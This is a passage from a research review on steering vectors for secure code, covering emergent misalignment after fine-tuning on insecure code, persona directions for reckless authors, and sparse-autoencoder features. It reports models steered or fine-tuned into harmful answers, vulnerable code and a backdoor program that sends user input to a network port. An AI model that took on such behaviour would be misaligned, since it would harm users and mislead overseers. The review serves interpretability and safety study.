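All these vectors come from comparisons involving a fine-tuned model, so they show what fine-tuning on insecure code does to a model. That may be quite different from what an ordinary model represents when it reads insecure code. SCS-Code, CrypSteer and DuoSteer all extract their vectors from models without this fine-tuning.

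Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) come closer. Cao and colleagues report that the pair found vectors that steer a model towards vulnerable code and also elicit harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. They found these vectors by optimising on a single example, which adjusts the vector but not the model's weights. This search can settle on any vector that yields vulnerable code, including one that makes the model act like a villain. By contrast, a difference of means contains only what already differs between the examples.

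### Who the model thinks is writing

Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5 14B is the best evidence that an unmodified model represents a harmful author separately from the text. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once after a prompt describing a careful writer. The words of the answer were identical both times, so the difference in activations over them reflects the description of the writer.

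Nadaf repeated this in medicine, finance, sports and code, and summarised each field with four directions. The four sets had an average overlap of 0.51, where random sets would score 0.0008 and identical sets 1. Code fitted the pattern only slightly less well than the other fields. Adding the shared directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned while the text remained coherent, whereas adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers.

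Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. It also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour the training was supposed to teach, so the model may have lost the ability to portray a bad character. Other evidence suggests the relevant structure exists early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 with vectors for traits such as "evil", which had 3 to 10 times the effect of random vectors.

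But Nadaf's prompts stated outright that the writer was reckless. The missing link is whether insecure code alone, with no such description, activates the same directions. A second experiment addresses this indirectly, using the teaching control. Let $M(\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a harmful answer minus the log-probability of a harmless one, on a question unrelated to code. The first training step on dataset $D$ moves the weights in the direction $\mathbf{u}_D$, and

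$$R_D = \nabla M(\theta)\cdot\mathbf{u}_D$$

measures how far that step favours the harmful answer. It was larger for insecure code than for the same code with a teaching request in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The model had learned nothing yet, so the difference must come from how it already processes the two datasets.

The effect is small, at about 7% of what the two datasets have in common. After correcting for scale, Nadaf found that a first training step on harmless chat favoured the harmful answers even more than one on insecure code did, so only the comparison between identical programs is informative. The effect also did not appear in the models' behaviour. After 375 steps, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the teaching models 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of Betley's result.

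### How solid the effect is

This reversal is one of several signs that the phenomenon is less stable than the GPT-4o results suggest. Nadaf cites *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* as evidence that it largely fails to reproduce in open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did induce misalignment, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. Most of the apparent rapid recovery after a handful of good examples disappeared when the researchers equalised the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

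*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't require a malicious character. It argues that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training, in which case insecure code would cause harmful answers without representing harmful intent. The main evidence against this comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Bad data made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Weakened safety training could still contribute in other models, and it fits the benchmarks of Cao and colleagues particularly well, because those measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

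Most work on secure-code steering uses open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. If fine-tuning on insecure code barely makes a model of that size misaligned, then a steering vector that leaves the model's ordinary answers unchanged is weak evidence that the vector contains no harmful intent. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B would be a better model for this test. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* names it and GPT-4o as the two models in which Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects.

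### A test for intent in a security vector

The direct test is to build several secure-minus-insecure vectors from one unmodified model, varying only what the flaw implies about its author. Take the same pairs of programs and place them after an ordinary request in one set and a teaching request in the other. In the additive picture, with $\mathbf{r}_{\text{intent}}$ pointing from harmful to benign intent,

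$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{plain}} = s\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{security}} + b\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{intent}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{teach}} = s\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{security}}$$

if the teaching request fully explains the flaw. Subtracting one from the other leaves $b\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{intent}}$, which researchers can compare with Nadaf's directions or add to the model by itself.

Comparing the two vectors by cosine would not be enough, because the cosine can be high even when one vector adds much more intent than the other. If the security and intent directions are perpendicular, with $s = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, but steering with the plain vector would add half a unit of intent for every unit of security.

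If the user in the teaching request asks only for vulnerable code, a model that writes the secure program is disobeying, so the vector also reflects disobedience. Asking for both a vulnerable example and a corrected one avoids this, because the user then wants both programs.

Two more vectors, one computed from accidental flaws and one from deliberate flaws, would separate the two kinds, with the same weakness types, languages and program lengths in each. Accidental flaws would come from programs that a model or a developer got wrong while trying to do the job properly. Yan and Yao's pairs for DuoSteer mostly fit this description. Deliberate flaws would come from programmers or models instructed to sabotage the task. A careless SQL query and a malicious one can be identical, in which case the two vectors have to match. The comparison is therefore only useful for flaws that show some sign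 of their purpose, such as a hidden password that always works.

Researchers would then subtract each vector from the unmodified model's activations, which pushes towards insecure code, and ask it questions unrelated to programming:

| Vectors that lead to harmful answers | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws only | The vector carries intent, but only when the code reveals it |
| Deliberate and accidental flaws, but not teaching examples | The model treats any unrequested flaw as a sign of bad faith |
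| All three | Flawed code is itself linked to harm, or the vectors carry something broad such as low quality |
| None | Any intent component is too weak to affect ordinary answers |

As in the transfer table, the vectors need equal lengths and a random-vector control. A vector built from working and broken programs would help with the third row by testing whether bad code of any kind has the effect. The findings of Dubiński and colleagues are a reason to ask each question both plainly and inside a coding template. The samples must also be fairly large, because even if none of 400 answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%.

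As of October 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison. Nadaf's study comes closest, but it compares training steps instead of steering vectors. The only hint from a secure-code vector is the event-planning answer that Wendlinger and colleagues printed, and one answer is not enough to distinguish benign intent from caution.

An easy first step would be to reuse existing vectors. Lu and colleagues made five models write less secure code by subtracting CrypSteer's direction, but nobody seems to have asked those steered models questions unrelated to code. If they answered Betley's eight questions as harmlessly as before, any harmful intent in the direction would be too weak to affect those answers, even at a strength that clearly makes their code less secure.

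## Decomposing a direction into dictionary features

Every test described so far requires researchers to guess what a vector might contain besides security, such as program length, correctness or harmful intent, and then build examples to check for that one confound. A sparse autoencoder might remove the need to guess, because it breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to name. Ideally, a researcher could use it to break down a "security" vector and find either a single security feature or a mixture of other features.

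### A dictionary learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f_i(\mathbf{h}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

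Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$, and $f_i$ is how active the entry is, which can never be negative. The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are also learned. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises total feature activity, so most features are zero on any given token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The network learns the features without labels, and researchers name them afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts that activate them.

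Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and those entries together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet

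One entry in the smallest dictionary responds to code with security vulnerabilities. Templeton and colleagues learned the dictionary without labels, but used a small labelled set of secure and vulnerable programs to find this entry. They fitted a linear classifier to the programs' feature values, then looked for features that distinguished the two groups. Searching a million entries with a small labelled set can easily turn up accidental matches, so the feature's behavior outside that set is the evidence that matters.

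The feature also activates on images of people bypassing security measures, even though the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. A second feature, from the largest dictionary, responds to discussions of backdoors in code, and to images of hidden cameras, advertisements for keyloggers and jewellery with a USB drive inside. If these features are the model's own concepts, those concepts cover much more than software. That breadth would fit the answer the SCS-Code vector produced about choosing a safe venue for a hometown event.

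To steer with a feature, Templeton and colleagues fixed its value at every token and kept the part of the activation that the dictionary misses unchanged. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote C code that reserved one byte too few for a string, which causes a buffer overflow. It also failed to free the memory it had allocated, which is mainly a reliability problem, so the feature may make the code sloppy rather than specifically insecure. The backdoor feature made Claude write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, with helpful comments and variable names like `socket_backdoor`. The feature seems to represent the topic of backdoors more than an intention to plant one, since someone planting a real backdoor would be unlikely to label it.

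A third feature responds to coding errors, including a variable misspelt as "rihgt" and division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. Raising it on correct code made the model produce a false error message. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore had separate dictionary features for unsafe code and broken code, which is weak evidence that security can be separated from correctness. But each steering result is a single published example, and Templeton and colleagues don't report how often the two features activate on the same programs.

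The researchers also compared features with difference-of-means vectors in seven cases. The vectors worked as well as the features in two cases and failed in five, including the one on coding errors. The comparison was unfair to the vectors because the researchers chose cases where steering with a feature had already worked, and built most of the vectors from only one or two examples on each side. They say that vectors built from more data may do as well as features or better.

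### Detecting faulty code

Later work applied dictionaries to faulty code on a larger scale. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used existing dictionaries for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They picked the features that changed most between buggy Java functions and their patched versions, and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to recognise the buggy ones. Tahimic and Cheng, whose steering results are discussed above, looked for single features at the end of the prompt that predict whether Gemma 2 2B will solve a Python task.

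Both studies summarise detection with the F1 score. A rule that calls every program faulty also gets a respectable F1 score, and it makes a useful comparison:

| Programs | Best F1 with dictionary features | F1 from calling everything faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Java bugs from GitHub | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Older real Java bugs (Defects4J) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Java bugs inserted on purpose (HumanEval) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
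| Python programs written by Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On Python, the feature's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random success, is only about 0.6. The result looks stronger than that because the model fails 70% of the tasks and the feature flags almost all of them.

The best Java result is evidence of detection, but the dataset has only 90 bugs, and holding out a fifth of the data leaves about 36 functions for testing. Melo and colleagues trained classifiers on every layer and with different numbers of features, so if 0.89 is the best of those results, it is partly luck. They compared these classifiers with others trained on word counts and with fine-tuned language models, which had only about 144 functions to learn from. They did not try a linear probe on the raw activations, so we can't tell whether the dictionary helped. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and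 Correct Code Generation* reports 71% to 87% accuracy for plain probes on safe and vulnerable programs, but it used different programs and a different measure.

The Java bugs also aren't mainly about security. In one printed example, the buggy function leaves a stray slash at the end of a database address. Melo and colleagues also cite a warning from Heap and colleagues, who found features in networks with random weights that looked as interpretable as those in trained networks. Such features can reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

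Tahimic and Cheng's steering results show that a feature's label can be misleading. They chose one feature because it was active mostly before incorrect programs, but steering with it made the model repeat the digit 8, and the tokens it promotes most are nearly all forms of "eight". The feature for correct programs worked better, but at the model's pass rate it would still break more programs than it repaired. Removing the correct-program feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. Many of the broken outputs were empty or contained only comments, so the model may need this direction to write code at all.

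Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that an ordinary dictionary may not contain a vulnerability feature. Training rewards reconstructing activations accurately, and a faint, rare signal contributes so little to the reconstruction that the network can drop it. They found that in deep layers, the difference between the mean activations for vulnerable and safe programs was less than 5% as long as the average activation. This makes it plausible that a dictionary would omit the signal, although the small ratio alone doesn't make vulnerabilities hard to detect, because a linear probe can subtract the average.

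Shan and colleagues train the dictionary and a vulnerability classifier together, so that the labels influence which features the network learns. They report gains of up to 319% in the Matthews correlation, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A 319% gain could be a rise from 0.10 to 0.42. The method may be useful for finding vulnerabilities, but it gives up the main advantage of a dictionary for our question, because once labels shape the features, any confound that separates vulnerable from safe programs can shape them too. Shan and colleagues removed near-duplicates and tested on later code, and they don't claim to have eliminated such confounds.

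None of these studies compares a security feature with a difference-of-means vector on generated code. Outside security, the evidence on steering with features is mixed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that features can outperform simple baselines, and treats a dictionary as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's basic results but found steering sensitive to the layer, strength and context, and had trouble distinguishing similar features. Steering worked better with the persona features for emergent misalignment, but Wang and colleagues selected those features by their effect on the model.

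### Passing the vector through the encoder

A steering vector has as many numbers as an activation, so a researcher can feed it to a sparse autoencoder's encoder and read off the active features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried this and explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why the resulting list is misleading. Even if the list for a "security" vector began with input validation, program length and a popular library, it would not settle whether the vector mixes correlated features.

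They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They used the same multiple-choice format as SCS-Code, with the answer letters shuffled, and a public dictionary of 16,384 features. As a control, they also passed in a vector of zeros, which has no ingredients. Four features were among the five most active for both vectors:

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
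|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Their values are nearly the same for both. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, also had features 4888 and 15603 at the top.

The cause is the constant $b_i$ in the encoder. Ordinary activations share a large component regardless of the text. In the direction of feature 4888 this component is strongly negative, so the encoder learns a large positive constant to cancel it, and the feature usually stays near zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another produces a kind of input the dictionary wasn't trained on. The subtraction removes the shared component but not the encoder's constant, which then activates the feature by itself. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the shared component.

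### A removed feature that looks like an added one

The second objection is that feature values can't be negative, but a steering vector often works by removing something. This would be a problem even if all the constants were zero. For each of Mayne and colleagues' seven vectors, 44 to 58 of the 100 features that differed most between the two sets of prompts were stronger in the negative set.

Take a dictionary with two entries, one for calling a dangerous function and one for validating input. Their directions have length one and a cosine of -0.8:

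$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{danger}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{valid}} = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$$

The insecure programs contain 2 units of the first feature, the secure programs contain none, and no program in either set validates its input. Secure minus insecure is therefore

$$\mathbf{v} = -2\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{danger}} = (-2,\ 0)$$

For simplicity, let the encoder weights equal the entry directions. Then the encoder returns

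$$f_{\text{danger}} = \max(0,\ -2) = 0, \qquad f_{\text{valid}} = \max(0,\ 1.6) = 1.6$$

A researcher reading this result would wrongly conclude that the vector adds input validation and has nothing to do with dangerous functions. The first error also makes the vector look better than it is, because validation sounds much more like a security concept than avoiding one function does. Steering with the reconstruction, $1.6\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{valid}}$, might not reveal the mistake, because it has a cosine of 0.8 with the original vector.

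Mayne and colleagues found a real case in a corrigibility vector. Feature 14004 was active on the prompts where correction was refused, so the vector pointed away from it, and the encoder gave it a value of zero. Feature 3517 was hardly active on either kind of prompt, but it has a cosine of -0.82 with feature 14004, and the encoder included it in the decomposition.

### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

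Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations of both sets separately, then subtracting the feature values. In the example, the insecure programs have feature values of 2 and 0 and the secure programs have 0 and 0, so subtracting the insecure values from the secure ones gives the correct differences, -2 and 0. The encoder receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative numbers.

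The resulting decomposition is exact if one keeps what the dictionary misses. Write $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ for the part of an activation that the decoder fails to rebuild. Then

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i\left(\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-}\right)\mathbf{d}_i + \left(\bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}^{+} - \bar{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}^{-}\right)$$

with bars for averages over the secure and insecure sets. This has the same form as the formula that showed how confounds enter a difference of means, except that the directions are now known and the leftover can be measured.

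The leftover may be large. If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.35}$, or about 59%, of an activation's typical distance from the average. The difference between the activations for a program and its repair can be much smaller than this error. Averaging over many pairs shrinks random errors, but if the dictionary has no entry for the length of an RSA key, for example, that part of the vector always ends up in the leftover. A careful study would steer with the listed features and the leftover separately. If the leftover lowered the vulnerability rate and the listed features did not, the list would not explain well how the vector works.

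Melo and colleagues chose features with a similar method, but they averaged the absolute differences. This discards the sign, so a feature that rises in half of the repairs and falls in the other half scores as highly as one that always rises.

Other methods keep the dictionary's directions and replace the encoder. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, searches for a small set of entries whose weighted sum points the same way as a given vector. This avoids the problem with the encoder's constants, but it avoids the second problem only if it allows negative weights. In the example, the best single entry is then the dangerous function at -2, which is correct. If negative weights aren't allowed, the best entry is again validation at 1.6.

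*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a new autoencoder on steering vectors, without a constant in the decoder or subtracting the vectors' average first. The weights still can't be negative, but a dictionary trained this way can learn "less of the dangerous function" as a separate entry. CrypSteer's 12,000 repair vectors would be natural training data. The method can only separate features whose proportions vary from one vector to another. If every repair adds security and length in the same proportion, they will share an entry.

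Even a correct decomposition may not determine what the vector does. Mayne and colleagues point out, but do not test, that its effect could depend on the activation it is added to. In the two-feature example, adding $\mathbf{v}$ to a program with 2 units of the dangerous function brings both features to zero. Adding it to a harmless program with neither feature gives $(-2,\ 0)$, which later layers may treat as 1.6 units of validation. The same vector would then remove a risk in one program and add unnecessary checks to another.

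### One entry or eleven

Even a perfect decomposition depends on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that an entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary became two more specific entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They call this feature splitting. An unsafe-code entry could split in the same way, into injection, memory errors and weak cryptography. A vector along the original entry would then look like one concept in a small dictionary and a mixture in a large one, even in the same model.

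The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to learn specific combinations instead of general features. Suppose a model represents an SQL injection flaw as one unit of a general "insecure" direction plus one unit of a perpendicular "database query" direction. With a separate entry for each direction, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. A single "insecure database query" entry, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the flaw equally well with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the same holds for every other kind of flaw. The finished dictionary could list ten specific flaws and no general one, even though the model uses a general direction for all of them.

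Comparing the directions of these combined entries would still reveal it, because any two would have a cosine of 0.5. Counting the entries would miss it. Lu and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for cryptographic repairs without a dictionary.

A missing entry is also inconclusive. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working entries. A dictionary could easily lack entries for rare weakness types that the model still represents.

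What a dictionary can supply is a list of suspects. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* goes a step further and edits the vector:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \alpha_1\mathbf{v} - \alpha_2\mathbf{v}_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3\mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$$

The second term collects features whose descriptions seem irrelevant to the goal, and the third adds relevant ones that the original examples missed. For secure code, one could subtract a suspected confound in this way, generate the programs again and see whether the vulnerability rate rises. In work on GPT-2 XL by Conmy and colleagues, cited by Mayne and colleagues, removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

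Whether a feature counts as noise depends on the vulnerability, so its description alone isn't enough to tell. For example, input validation is a confound in a vector for weak hash functions but may be most of the repair for path traversal.

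## What predicts success for steering directions across many behaviours

Each secure-code study covers one concept, so there is little to compare its cosines and accuracies with. Studies of many behaviours can provide that comparison. They are designed to find measurements, mostly taken before any steering, that distinguish a coherent direction from an average of unrelated ones.

### Average gains can hide losses

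In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), an early comparison across many behaviours, Tan and colleagues found that the same vector could push a model toward the target behaviour on one multiple-choice question and away from it on another, and that some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Part of the variation correlated with features unrelated to the behaviour, such as whether the target answer was "A" or "B".

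A simple formula shows how such a bias can hide in an average. Suppose steering changes the score of the target answer on question $i$ by

$$\Delta_i = g + z_i m$$

where $g$ is the effect on the behaviour, $m$ is the effect of the letter, and $z_i$ is $+1$ if the target answer is A and $-1$ if it is B. With $g = 1$ and $m = 1.5$, the score rises by 2.5 on the A questions and falls by 0.5 on the B questions. The average gain is 1, which looks like success, although half the questions moved the wrong way. Shuffling the letters in the training pairs removes most of the letter from the vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the model responds equally to steering under both letters.

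Braun and colleagues studied 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They built a steering vector for each behaviour from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, they measured how steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. On average, the vectors shifted the gap in the intended direction, but they shifted it in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A shift in the wrong direction can be tiny, however, and need not change the answer.

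They also extracted vectors with seven prompt formats, some of which added an instruction or five worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors worked about equally well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2025) found that largely the same behaviours were easy to steer with each format. Results for individual questions differed much more between formats, and one format's results were negatively correlated with those of several others.

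Two vectors can therefore have similar average results while helping on different prompts. CrypSteer and the multiple-choice vector had similar averages on Llama 3.1, and Lu and colleagues could compare them prompt by prompt to see whether they help on the same ones.

### Agreement and separation

Two measurements predicted which behaviours were steerable. Agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$:

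$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{v})$$

Take two sets of four difference vectors, all of length 5:

| Set | Difference vectors | Their average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | (5, 0), (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, -3) | (4.5, 0) | 0.9 |
| Mixed | (4, 3), (4, -3), (-3, 4), (-3, -4) | (0.5, 0) | 0.1 |

In the mixed set, half the differences point against the average, so they mostly cancel and leave a vector a ninth as long as the coherent one.

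When all the differences have the same length, agreement equals the length of their average, the steering vector, divided by the length of a single difference. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Lengths varied little within each dataset, so these ratios correspond to agreement of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25.

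The separation index $d'$ instead measures how far apart the two sets of examples lie along the steering direction. Project every activation onto the difference-of-means line, the line through the two averages, and compute

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each set's positions on the line. If secure programs average 1 and insecure ones -1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets, $d'$ is 4. With bell-shaped distributions, a random secure program then outscores a random insecure one 99.8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 1 and the figure drops to 76%.

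Unlike $d'$, agreement depends on how the examples are paired. Subtracting one example in a pair from the other removes what they share, so the differences can agree well even if the two sets overlap along the line.

Across the 36 behaviours, both measurements correlated significantly with the average steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The correlation with average effect may partly reflect steering strength. The experiments added each vector at its natural length, and vectors from incoherent datasets are short because their differences cancel, so those behaviours received a weaker push. Steering strength is less likely to explain the correlation with wrong-way movement, because shortening a vector doesn't change its direction.

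Braun also trained linear classifiers on the same activations, and they fully separated the two sets even for behaviours that steered poorly. But the thesis measured this separation on the training examples, and a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions even if their labels are random. Separation along the steering vector is therefore more informative.

This evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. Braun also points out that the evidence doesn't prove causation, because a coherent representation inside the model could produce both high agreement and good steering.

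### Confounds can raise both measurements

Neither measurement shows what a coherent direction represents. In the earlier example with three features (security, length and error handling), the confounds improved separation, and they also raise agreement. If each pair's difference also includes unrelated variation of magnitude 2, the agreement is 0.45 when only security recurs from pair to pair and 0.58 when length and error handling recur too.

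When Braun put an instruction before each question, ten pairs were enough, for most behaviours, to give a vector whose cosine with the full vector was above 0.95. With the plain multiple-choice format, reaching 0.95 took about 150 pairs. The differences may have agreed more with instructions because the same instructions recur in every pair. The resulting vectors steered no better, although the comparison may be slightly unfair to them because all the test questions used the plain format.

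A single SCS-Code pair has a cosine of roughly 0.7 with the final vector, as estimated earlier from the convergence test, compared with an agreement of about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours in Llama 2. The SCS-Code direction therefore looks coherent, but its small effect on security in Llama 3.1 suggests that it may represent something other than secure coding.

### When the direction changes with the question

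In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied where the disagreement between difference vectors comes from. "Rank-1" means steering with a single vector. They tested 20 concepts, such as humour, malice and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they wrote five pairs of prompts, with one prompt encouraging the concept and the other discouraging it. They combined each pair with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer.

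They scaled each difference vector to length one and split the variation by analysis of variance, which separates the effects of several factors. With $p$ for the prompt pair and $q$ for the question, the split is

$$\hat{\mathbf{d}}_{pq} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{a}_p + \mathbf{b}_q + \mathbf{e}_{pq}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the overall average, $\mathbf{a}_p$ is the shift due to the prompt pair, $\mathbf{b}_q$ is the shift due to the question, and $\mathbf{e}_{pq}$ is the remainder for that combination. On average, the prompt pair accounted for 16% of the variation, the question for 42% and the remainder for 42%. Robertson and colleagues conclude that when the question effect is large, different contexts need different directions, so no single vector can work for all of them.

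The 42% is a share of the variation around the average, so its share of the total depends on how large the average is. If the average accounts for 80% of the vectors' squared length, the question effect is 42% of the remaining 20%, or about 8% of the total, and a single vector still fits well. If the average accounts for only 10%, the question effect is about 38% of the total.

Chance also inflates the question's share of the variation. With 100 questions and five prompt pairs, about 20% of the variation would be attributed to the question and less than 1% to the prompt pair even if all of it were random. A standard correction for this gives about 30% for the question, 19% for the prompt pair and 51% for the remainder. The question still accounts for more than the prompt pair, but by a much smaller margin.

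Robertson and colleagues also define granularity as the average cosine between differences for the same question divided by the average cosine between all differences. A high value means that the prompts agree on each question but the direction changes from one question to the next. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity correlated at -0.46 with the best steering score, which averages how strongly an answer shows the concept and how coherent it is. Their published values give a correlation between about -0.4 and -0.5 within each model, so differences between models don't explain the relationship. The relationship is moderate, and the best scores are somewhat inflated because the search selected settings on the same questions used to compute the scores.

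Cryptographic repairs appear to be easier to steer than this measure would predict. If we treat the kind of repair as the question and the programming language as the prompt, the average cosines that Lu and colleagues report imply a granularity of roughly 4, compared with 0.73 to 1.30 for the 20 concepts. A single vector should do badly at that granularity, but CrypSteer raised security for nearly every kind of repair. The comparison is rough because the outcomes are on different scales, but it does show that a small shared component can steer well even when a direction varies greatly between contexts.

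Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They searched over layers and strengths, with 50 trials per search. The layers where the difference vectors agreed most at the last prompt token were usually good places to steer. Restricting the search to the best 15 layers by this measure reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no loss in the final score, though it noticeably worsened results for 8 of the 60 combinations. A poor result at one fixed layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable security direction.

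They also tried building better vectors. Giving less weight to inconsistent prompts changed almost nothing. Steering along the main axis on which the questions differed, instead of the shared direction, lowered the score by an average of 18.8 points in a test of eight concepts. Scaling the differences to equal length before averaging helped 12 of the 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, and none lost more than a point. The gain was largest for the Golden Gate Bridge concept, where a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest. CrypSteer's repair vectors needed the same scaling for the same reason.

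The direction for "cryptographic", one of the 20 concepts, is among the most stable. The concept is a habit of mentioning encryption and blockchain in every answer, so its stability is not evidence about secure code.

### Readable but not aligned with the output

Even a direction that separates examples well can have no effect on the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, explains many such failures with the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer, as though no layers remained:

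$$\hat{t}_\ell = \arg\max_t\ \left[U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\right]_t$$

As before, $U$ turns an activation into token scores, and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling step just before it. The token with the highest score at layer $\ell$ is $\hat{t}_\ell$. Billa measures output alignment as the share of prompts for which this token is the right answer.

The accuracy of trained probes was a poor predictor of steering success. In Gemma 2 2B, probes classified the prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first, but steering in the early layers had no effect. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target answer's probability by 0.004, while steering at the layer with the best output alignment raised it by 0.350, the largest gain at any layer. In DuoSteer, the probe accuracy of attention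 heads also did not predict how they affected the choice of safe code.

To compare concepts, Billa built 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. In five models, a set's best output alignment at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across the 23 or 24 sets with usable results in each model. The sets had to follow the same design, because the correlation was only 0.18 among prompt sets with different formats and numbers of answers. Comparing vulnerability types would raise the same problem, since their tasks and languages differ too.

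Some of the high correlation comes from concepts with almost no output alignment and almost no steering effect. Leaving out concepts with alignment below 10% lowered the correlation to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. In one exception, even and odd numbers, alignment was 27% but steering changed the probability by less than 0.01. The steering vector did not point towards the answer "odd", which ranked below 13,000th among the tokens it promoted.

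The test is also biased towards this predictor, because steering succeeds if it raises the probability of one token, and the logit lens reads out single tokens. Secure code, however, usually depends on choices spread over many tokens. Steering can work without output alignment at the steered layer, because later layers can turn a vector that promotes no particular answer into one that does. Steering at the middle layer had little or no effect on Billa's factual prompts, but Braun and colleagues changed behaviour by steering at layer 13 of 32.

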